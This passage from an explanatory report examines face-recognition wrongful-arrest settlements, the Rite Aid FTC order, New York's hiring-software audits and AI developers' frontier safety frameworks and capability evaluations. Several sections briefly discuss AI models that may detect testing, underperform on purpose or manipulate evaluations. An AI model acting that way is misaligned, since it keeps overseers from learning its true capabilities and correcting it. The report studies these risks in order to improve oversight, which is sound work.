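Under these rules police could not have run the search that led to Williams, because shoplifting is not on the list.

The forms must show the original picture, any edits to it and anything that makes it unreliable, such as poor light. They must also state how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) explains that this number reveals how many of those photographs the software failed to return as a lead. If a database holds six photographs of a man and the search returns only one, a defence lawyer has good reason to question the match.

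### Why a match spoils a lineup

The restriction on lineups is probably the most important part of the settlement. A lineup is supposed to test a suspicion that police formed in some other way. Face recognition software picks people because they look like the person in the picture. An innocent suspect it finds is therefore likely to look like the culprit to a witness too, which results in what the ACLU calls a "rigged lineup".

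Suppose the software names a suspect in 100 cases and is right in 50 of them. Witnesses identify a guilty suspect 80% of the time. They wrongly identify an innocent suspect 60% of the time if the suspect closely resembles the culprit, and 10% of the time otherwise.

| | Innocent suspects with no special resemblance | Innocent suspects who are lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects identified | 40 | 40 |
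| Innocent suspects identified | 5 | 30 |
| Share of identifications that are wrong | 11% | 43% |

The percentages are invented to illustrate a real problem. An officer who treats the lineup as a second, independent piece of evidence will be far too confident. A more accurate algorithm would put fewer innocent people in lineups, but those it did include might resemble the culprit even more closely.

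The settlement also changes how police run lineups. Witnesses see one photograph at a time and must state how confident they are. Police may not use the photograph the software returned or tell the witness about the search. The officer running the lineup must not know which picture shows the suspect, and the witness must have seen the crime, unlike the person who picked out Williams.

### What the error rates contributed

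Statistical findings played a secondary role in the settlement. The ACLU argued that the software performs worse for people of colour and on security camera footage, and Detroit must teach investigators that it misidentifies people of colour more often. NIST found this pattern in many algorithms but not all, so the training would be more useful if it gave figures for the product Detroit uses. None of the central terms in the ACLU's summary sets a maximum error rate or requires a test of the software. The rules are meant to stop police from acting on a match alone, because any match may be wrong.

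Detroit's rule has an advantage over Virginia's, which required a true positive rate of 98%, because Detroit's police cannot comply by buying an algorithm with a better score. But the rule also gives them no reason to prefer a fairer algorithm, and a bad one could still lead detectives to question many innocent people.

The settlement also required police to review their old cases. Within 180 days, the department's civil rights division had to examine every arrest and warrant up to 10 August 2023 that followed a face recognition lead, using a log that began on 22 February 2017. For each case, the reviewers had to record whether police had held a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If they had none, the department had to tell the prosecutor.

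The review could produce a count that researchers have lacked of how often one police force arrested people on a match alone. However, the clause on the review does not require the department to publish the results.

### Why one victim mattered more than a differential

Less than a year before the arrest, Detroit residents urged the city's Board of Police Commissioners to ban face recognition, warning that it would lead to false arrests, according to the Metro Times. The commissioners and Mayor Mike Duggan stood by the technology and said police would not abuse it.

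Police can accept that the software makes more mistakes for Black people and still say that a trained person will catch them, as the sheriff's office in Oregon and the British Home Office both did. Williams's arrest showed that people had failed to catch one, and it gave him the right to sue. A higher false match rate affects a whole group, but a court will normally hear a claim for damages only from someone harmed by a mistake. Once Williams had sued, his lawyers could demand internal documents and question officers, which NIST could not do.

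The $300,000 payment may have mattered less than the four years of court supervision. The sum is small for a city of Detroit's size, and the city could have paid it without changing its rules. The supervision is a heavier burden because, until June 2028, the police may not propose changes that weaken the new protections, and either side can ask the judge to enforce the agreement.

Even so, repeated failures and the publicity they attracted contributed to the settlement. The department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after Williams's arrest it wrote a policy specific to face recognition, with three separate sign-offs. The Metro Times noted that wrongful arrests continued under the new policies. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. She sued that August, and within days the police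 chief announced new limits on lineups. By then the city faced three such lawsuits. The settlement still fell short of the ban that residents had requested in 2019.

### The same mistake elsewhere

The agreement binds only Detroit. In a letter to the state's police, the ACLU of Maryland listed at least six lawsuits over wrongful arrests, three of them from Detroit and the others from New Jersey, Georgia and Texas. It said that in most known cases police had arrested an innocent person despite a written warning that a match was only a lead. Detroit's new forms carry a similar warning in capital letters. Given that record, the warning will probably prevent fewer wrongful arrests than the rule that police must find other evidence.

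People filed further wrongful-arrest suits in Florida and Maryland in 2026. According to McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated the software's possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they should have investigated them independently. Six years after the Williams case became public, other departments were still making the mistake that led to the lawsuit against Detroit. Police chiefs in other states have no duty to follow Detroit's settlement, and may not expect to be sued.

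Lawsuits also depend on someone finding out that police used the software. Williams learned of it because officers showed him the pictures and one suggested the computer had made a mistake. A suspect who never learns about the search has no reason to challenge it, and one who accepts a plea deal may never get the chance. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

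### Do police follow their own safeguards?

The value of a settlement like Detroit's depends on whether officers obey it. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, says a *Washington Post* investigation found that officers "routinely ignore protocol" and arrest the person at the top of the software's list of matches without investigating. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants police use banned however accurate the software is, so "routinely" may overstate the evidence.

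The inspector general for the New York Police Department (NYPD), part of the city's Department of Investigation, published more systematic evidence on 17 November 2026 in a review of the force's face recognition. The NYPD largely complied with a 2020 city law that requires it to publish its surveillance policies, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, but the inspector general found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. A force can therefore comply with a disclosure law while its officers neglect the procedures it has disclosed.

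The NYPD's rules require a second analyst to examine each match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. About a third of searches by the Intelligence Division had no supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). That figure does not cover the about 26,000 searches that a separate unit, the Facial Identification Section, handled in 2025.

A possible match from the Intelligence Division led police to Trevis Williams, whom they arrested in April 2025 over a case of public lewdness in Manhattan. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented him, traced the match through police records. A detective sent the video to the Facial Identification Section, which found no match. A few hours later the detective uploaded the possible match, which came from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division.

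Police held Trevis Williams for two days, although he is six feet two and the man they were looking for was about five feet six. His lawyer said prosecutors continued the case even after the defence offered evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

Searching again elsewhere after a negative result weakens any safeguard based on accuracy. If two units each have a 5% chance of returning a wrong person when the culprit is in neither database, and their mistakes are independent, a detective who tries both has a 9.75% chance of getting a false lead. Testing either unit's software would not reveal the higher figure. Banning second searches could sometimes prevent investigators from finding the right person, but they should at least record the first result and tell the prosecutor about it.

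Legal Aid has counted seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in New York over five years. That is few compared with tens of thousands of searches, but the count includes only cases Legal Aid knows about. The inspector general's findings are better evidence about the safeguards because they do not depend on a victim coming forward, but they do not show how many matches were wrong.

Meanwhile, published accuracy results had led the NYPD to make its policy more reassuring. In November 2023 it rewrote the section on unequal effects to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology", according to the revision history in its *Facial Recognition: Impact and Use Policy* (2026). More accurate software is relevant to that section, but it does not excuse the lack of a supervisor's review.

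### The case against Rite Aid

The FTC can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In December 2023 it alleged that Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The company had built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the system reported a match, staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

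According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. Within five days it sent more than 900 alerts for a single image, from over 130 shops between New York and Seattle. One person could not have visited them all in that time, so it was clear without laboratory testing that something was wrong. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones.

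The FTC chiefly accused Rite Aid of taking no reasonable steps to find out how often the system was wrong. The company had not tested the software before using it, asked its suppliers whether they had tested it, or tracked false matches afterwards. The failure to investigate possible bias also counted against the user of the software in the Bridges case. An organisation that fears bad publicity may prefer not to measure its error rate, but the FTC's approach gives it a reason to do so, because it can face enforcement action if it doesn't.

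Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations but agreed to a settlement. The settlement barred it from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid later used a similar system, it would have to test the system before launch and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions close to those in its shops. The tests had to measure how often the system was wrong and whether errors varied with characteristics such as race, sex and age. Rite Aid would have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks to customers.

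This is much closer to a useful testing rule than Virginia's because it covers false matches, real conditions and repeated tests, and sets a consequence. It has no maximum error rate, so the company and the FTC could still have disagreed about which risks were under control.

The ban only prevented Rite Aid from bringing the system back, because the company had stopped using it in 2020, the year Reuters published an investigation of it. Rite Aid said it had stopped before the FTC's inquiry began. No one could see whether the testing rule worked, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, before the five-year ban ended. The order did not bind other retailers, though it may have made them more careful.

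### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and employees seeking promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. In principle, the audits can expose bias without a campaigner, a complaint from a victim or an investigation.

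The audit calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If the tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The employer might still face a discrimination claim under other laws, and the audit could become evidence against it.

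In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for published audits and notices at 391 employers. They found audits at 18 and notices at 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such software at all and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which the city defined narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with a CV can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot check that claim from a website. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", since a missing audit could mean either that the employer is exempt or that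 it is breaking the law.

This discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, perhaps because hiring software in New York is mostly fair by this measure. But an employer that gets a poor result can also give the score less weight, decide that the law no longer applies and publish nothing. If enough employers do so, the published results will be good even if many of the tools are biased. Giving a biased score less weight might help applicants a little, so the law could have an effect that the published audits do not show.

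Enforcement did not make up for this weakness. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied largely on complaints and received two in the law's first two years, according to a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, so few would know to complain. The department checked 32 companies and found one breach, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place.

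Compulsory audits could still work under a different law. The city could require every large employer to state whether it uses such software and to explain any claim that it is exempt, which inspectors could then check. If the law also set a minimum ratio, or required employers to explain a low one, the audit result would have some influence on whether they keep the tool.

### What outside auditors need

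In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) had anticipated some of these problems. They compared proposals for AI audits with existing systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and identified five features that matter: how auditors choose what to examine, whether they are independent, what access and legal protection they have, what standards they apply, and what must happen after they report. They criticised lawmakers, including New York's, for focusing on what an audit contains and assuming that companies would commission it themselves.

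One reason for concern is that the company being audited may pay the auditor. Raji and colleagues point to "conflicted reporting" about an audit of HireVue, a hiring software company. The consultants worked under terms that let HireVue control publication. By contrast, the Gender Shades auditors chose which companies to re-test and published the results without asking permission. Outsiders can also identify harms that a company does not want to look for. Raji and colleagues credit Gender Shades with leading NIST to examine demographic differences. This slightly overstates its influence, because NIST had begun its own work on them by 2017.

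Outsiders usually lack sufficient access to company information. Every established audit system that the researchers examined gave auditors some access to confidential information, such as accounts or the inside of a factory. Independent AI auditors, however, often must rely on public interfaces, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against these auditors or attack their methods. The lawsuit in Detroit and the FTC's investigation partly solved the access problem, because lawyers and regulators can demand records.

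Even a system that tests well needs limits on its use. Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", based on a method it attributed to the ACLU. Raji and colleagues point out that accuracy did not address the legal complaints about how the company had collected its photographs.

Their recommendations come mainly from other American industries and may not all transfer to AI. A factory's emissions are easier to define than fairness in hiring, and developers update software much more often than companies rebuild factories. But the New York law is a fair test of one of their warnings, since it specified what an audit should contain but let employers decide whether they needed one.

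### The audits nobody writes about

Birhane and colleagues observed that audits had the most visible effects when they named a target and attracted publicity, and the Detroit and Rite Aid cases fit that pattern. It is harder to say how much more effective such audits are than others. The academic studies in the researchers' sample came mostly from computing conferences, and the researchers did not search general science journals or specialist journals in economics and sociology. They chose auditors outside universities, such as journalists and law firms, as examples, so their work cannot give a success rate for each kind.

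A more serious problem is that people are less likely to write about an audit that changed nothing. Suppose 20 of 200 audits lead to a change, and journalists and researchers describe all 20 of those but only 20 of the other 180. Someone who reads all 40 accounts will think that half of audits lead to a change, when only one in ten do. Audits that a company commissions and then keeps secret make the problem worse.

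There is also some bias in the other direction, because a company may quietly repair a fault without crediting the auditor, as Amazon may have done with its gender classifier. Nobody knows how many such repairs there are, but unreported failures are probably more common, since an employer or police force that has improved its system usually has reason to say so.

An auditor can avoid much of this bias by following up on every recommendation it makes, as New York's police inspector general does. OIG-NYPD (2026) covers 275 recommendations that the police had responded to between 2015 and the end of 2025. The NYPD had fully implemented 159 (58%), partly implemented or accepted in principle another 53, and rejected 47. It was still considering seven, and changes in technology or procedure had made the other nine irrelevant.

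That is a better record than one would expect from the literature on AI audits, but most of the recommendations had nothing to do with AI, and the inspector general may have avoided some that the police were sure to refuse. The inspector general also has a permanent office and can return to the same police force every year, while most academic auditors publish once and move on. But "implemented" can mean only that the police have written a new rule. The NYPD's Intelligence Division skipped supervisors' approval of face recognition matches even though a rule already required it.

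## How are dangerous-capability evaluations supposed to trigger action?

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for their models and specify what the company will do when a model reaches one. The developers hope to deal with some dangers before anyone is hurt. In contrast, Detroit's police accepted strict rules only after a wrongful arrest, and the FTC acted against Rite Aid after thousands of false matches.

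Three leading examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. All three follow roughly the same steps:

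1. The company describes how a model could contribute to severe harm.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes plausible.
3. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity.
4. A high enough score, or some other sign, counts as a warning.
5. Executives or a committee judge whether the model has reached the threshold.
6. If it has, or might have, the company adds safeguards before releasing it.

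### From a scenario to a threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could guide the work.

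Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need. It also has lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach Critical for cyberattacks is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

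These thresholds describe effects in the outside world, which no laboratory can measure directly. Their wording also leaves room for disagreement. A model that doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon is clearly a serious danger if the chance rises from 10% to 20%, but not clearly if it rises from one in a million to two in a million.

The companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. For example, if extra computing power and better algorithms normally each bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together, doubling the rate would bring two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic would count either an expected or an observed doubling. Google's nearest equivalent applies once a model "has been used to accelerate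 AI development" well beyond historical rates, so Google could confirm that a model had reached the threshold only after the acceleration had begun.

### Tests and warning scores

Testers can't safely check whether a novice with a chatbot could release a pathogen, so they use stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory problems or simulated computer networks for the model to attack. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the steps in order for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts with the scenarios, assesses the model against both levels, covers tests by outsiders, considers whether the model recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose, and then reaches a conclusion.

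For AI research, Google can also use its own experience, because it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort than it does into automating this work. The Argon report found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it.

A warning has to come before a model reaches the danger level, because models improve between tests. Google sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. How early the warning must come depends on the pace of progress. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures that pace with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,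 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they more than triple in six months, so a warning set at half the danger level would come too late if a company tested every six months.

Anthropic's early policy called for such a margin, a sixfold buffer meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a larger model crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It also stopped naming the decisive tests in advance, because tests chosen that way might miss new risks or give false alarms. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

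If a model reaches Google's alert threshold but Google decides that it is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include updating the threshold. That is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy. But British police chiefs also had reasons for undoing their stricter setting in 2024, and outsiders could not check those reasons at the time. *Evaluation Cards* recommended stating beforehand which results will lead to action. Neither Anthropic's policy nor Google's framework specifies a score that would trigger action.

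### Who decides, and what must follow

In all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to release it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; outside reviewers in some cases | A committee of the board | Internal legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
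| What must follow when a model reaches a threshold | For weapons, protections at least as strong as the present ones; for automated research, a longer list of security and monitoring projects | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | At a critical level, a written safety case and approval before external release |
| What the company may do if rivals are less careful | Proceed without meeting its own recommendations for the industry | Adjust its safeguards | Count the added risk of its own release as lower |

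Google does not identify the people or committee behind its "governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin.

Anthropic is more specific. Its experts write a risk report every three to six months, staff criticise it, and the two named officers decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They then send the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers already impose similar risks.

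Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers. But reviewers have 30 days to comment and may receive the report after the two officers have approved it, so a critical review could appear after Anthropic has acted. The company says it will try to move the review earlier.

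The safeguards are fairly concrete. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises software that screens for dangerous requests and answers, controls on customers exempt from the screening, rewards for people who find ways around it, and protection against theft of the model. Google recommends a level of security for each threshold and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

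The frameworks differ in how they treat models inside the company. Google's approval process for misuse risks applies to external release, though it also covers high-risk internal uses of models that could automate research or undermine human control. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, which is the stronger rule for cyberattacks because someone could steal a model, or the model could do damage during a test, before any customer uses it.

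None of the frameworks specifies how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praised its clearer link between tests and safeguards but objected that it set no level of assurance and was therefore a weak commitment. The same objection applies to Google's "acceptable level". British guidance on live facial recognition at least suggests a limit on false alerts, and laboratory tests can show whether a system meets it.

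### When rivals are less careful

*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked OpenAI's rival clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had really changed before making any adjustment, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions would make it harder to weaken safeguards quietly, but a company could meet the last one with safeguards only slightly better than a careless competitor's.

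As part of its ordinary risk assessment, Google considers whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

Anthropic's promises to delay a highly capable model depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

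This is weaker than Anthropic's original promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI. The first company to release a dangerous model raises it to 3%, and four later companies each add 0.1 percentage points, bringing it to 3.4%. Each later company can truthfully say that its own release adds little. Once they have all released their models, the first can say that withdrawing its model alone would achieve little. If all five withdrew, the risk would fall by 2.4 points. A company that cannot influence the others can reasonably consider only the risk it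 adds, but if every company does this, none has a reason to stop. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough.

### Showing a capability and ruling it out

If a model breaks into a realistic, well-defended network, testers know it has that ability. They learn much less if it fails. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a one-in-eight chance of failing 20 times in a row, yet an attacker who made 50 independent attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

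Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a good example of the difference. Anthropic had to decide whether it crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level AI research. METR separately measured the model's time horizon:

- Test: software tasks of widely varying length.
- Human baseline: the time a skilled person needs for each task, measured where possible and otherwise estimated.
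- Score: a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous model's horizon had been about five hours.
- Conclusion: Anthropic determined that the model did not cross the threshold.

METR's score could not have settled the question by itself, because it measures a time horizon on software tasks, not whether AI can replace a researcher. If a framework did set its threshold in hours, the same score would lead to three different conclusions, depending on where the threshold was.

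| Imaginary threshold | Position relative to the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Below it | The model has probably reached the threshold |
| 40 hours | Inside it | The model may or may not have reached the threshold |
| 100 hours | Above it | The model has probably not reached the threshold, at least on these tasks |

At 40 hours, a company that acts only when a capability has been demonstrated would do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule the capability out would add safeguards. Only the second, precautionary rule offers any protection when the test is too weak to show whether the model has the capability.

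Anthropic was in a similar position with Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) said on its page of policy updates that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore didn't rely on the finding that the model was below the threshold, and published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI also used the precautionary rule in August 2026, when it paused some internal work on its unreleased Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

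### Why promise in advance?

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that developers should commit to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying if they do not. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if it does. Those who expect no danger lose little by agreeing, because they don't expect the condition to be met.

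An advance promise also commits a company to a response before it has a finished model, a launch date and impatient customers, and gives staff time to prepare. Security takes a long time to build, so a company that starts only after a bad result will have to choose between a long delay and an unsafe release. Anthropic considers the pressure on its own teams to prepare early one of its policy's successes, and now publishes safety goals partly to maintain that pressure.

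One objection is that a company can rewrite its own promise. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026. Its board must approve changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes what has changed. Outsiders can therefore see when a promise weakens, but the policy gives them no way to stop it.

Another problem is that a company may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold until people have used it for months. A framework also has no response ready for a danger that nobody thought to list. Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of its listed levels as an acceptable risk for release, though Google says it keeps looking for new areas of risk.

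A company may also be unable to provide the safeguards that an if-then commitment requires. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry defend against theft by the best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to achieve this alone. A promise to wait for safeguards that may take years to build is in effect a promise to stop, and a company with close competitors will be tempted to change it.

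Precise promises can be easy to check but rest on the wrong measure, as Virginia's 98% rule did. A fixed score on a 2023 test of AI research would probably have been only slightly better by 2026. Anthropic and Google avoided that mistake by leaving more to judgement, but this makes it much harder for outsiders to say that they have broken a promise. A reasonable compromise would be to leave the choice of tests open but specify who decides, by when, what happens if the result is unclear, and which reasons the company must publish.

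### Harder to act on than an error rate

Dangerous-capability evaluations usually test for harm that has not happened, whereas the National Physical Laboratory could count the mistakes of an algorithm that British police were already using. Without that harm, there is no victim who can sue, as Robert Williams did, and no record of past attacks to show how well the tests predict them. If a company adds safeguards and no attack follows, it cannot easily show that the safeguards prevented one.

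The stand-in tasks are another source of doubt. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that even METR's carefully built scale is uneven. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people half an hour. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Someone who watched only the time horizon could be too alarmed by the first gain and not alarmed enough by the second.

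Human baselines are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better at showing how fast models are improving than at showing exactly how capable one model is, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether that model has crossed a threshold.

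Weak prompting can make a model look safer than it is. Models usually perform better when testers let them reason step by step, or collect several answers and keep the best. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out these basic techniques, though it thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models' capabilities by much. Criminals can spend more time on their prompts than testers do, and may have better tools a year after a model's release. Google tries to allow for this by giving models extra computing power during testing, along with the kinds of tools people are likely to build around them.

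A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A low score could then mean either that the model lacks a capability or that it withheld it, and giving it more tasks of the same kind would not show which. NIST does not have this problem with face recognition algorithms, because they cannot tell a test photograph from any other.

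Finally, models can become too capable for the tests to measure. METR (2026) had already warned in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. This is one reason the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that there were few very long tasks and that the times humans would need for many of them were guesses. When a model can do almost everything in a test, the result sets a lower limit on its capability but no upper limit.

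METR responded with harder tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach 100 hours about seven months after they reach 27. Longer tests are also expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the tasks might be too easy for the best models before the people finished.

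Evaluators who see a company's internal evidence can still be unsure what it shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot judge how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

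### How much certainty is enough?

Evidence this weak can justify adding safeguards to a model, even though it would be wrong to arrest someone on it. Safeguards don't punish anyone. They have drawbacks for the company and its users, such as slower answers or refusals of legitimate questions about biology, but they make everyone less exposed to a disaster.

How likely a dangerous capability must be to justify acting depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a model would cause $10 billion of harm if it had a certain capability, and safeguards would prevent half of that harm. If the safeguards cost $20 million, they are worth having when the chance that the model has the capability is above 0.4%. If the only way to prevent the same $5 billion of harm is a delay that costs $2 billion, the chance has to be above 40%. A larger possible harm would lower both thresholds. An unclear test result can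 therefore justify screening a model's answers but not delaying its release for a year. The difference in cost also helps explain why companies find it easier to promise safeguards than pauses.

If no test can rule a capability out, a strict precautionary rule requires the same safeguards for every new model, whatever its score. In Zhang and Esposito's terms, the tests would have no value, because no result could change the decision. The rule works better with several levels of safeguards. A company might apply basic safeguards to every advanced model without waiting for a test, and use test results to decide which models need stronger ones. This requires tests hard enough that some models still fail them.

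## When have dangerous-capability evaluations changed a release?

Developers have usually responded to worrying results by adding safeguards and releasing the model anyway. There are partial exceptions: Anthropic kept a model with exceptional hacking skills off general sale in April 2026, and OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August. The US government ordered the clearest withdrawal, in June 2026.

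### Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. All its earlier models had only had the baseline level. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

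Anthropic published the test results in Claude Opus 4's system card, the technical report that a developer releases with a new model. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times as high.

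| Test | How Anthropic meant to read the score | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the group without Claude | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant extra risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virology task | Under 50% rules out the need for ASL-3; over 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions answered better than experts | Concern at 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

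Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on one virology task, scored far below the limit for expert knowledge, and stayed just inside the acceptable range in the planning trial. Anthropic decided the trial result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

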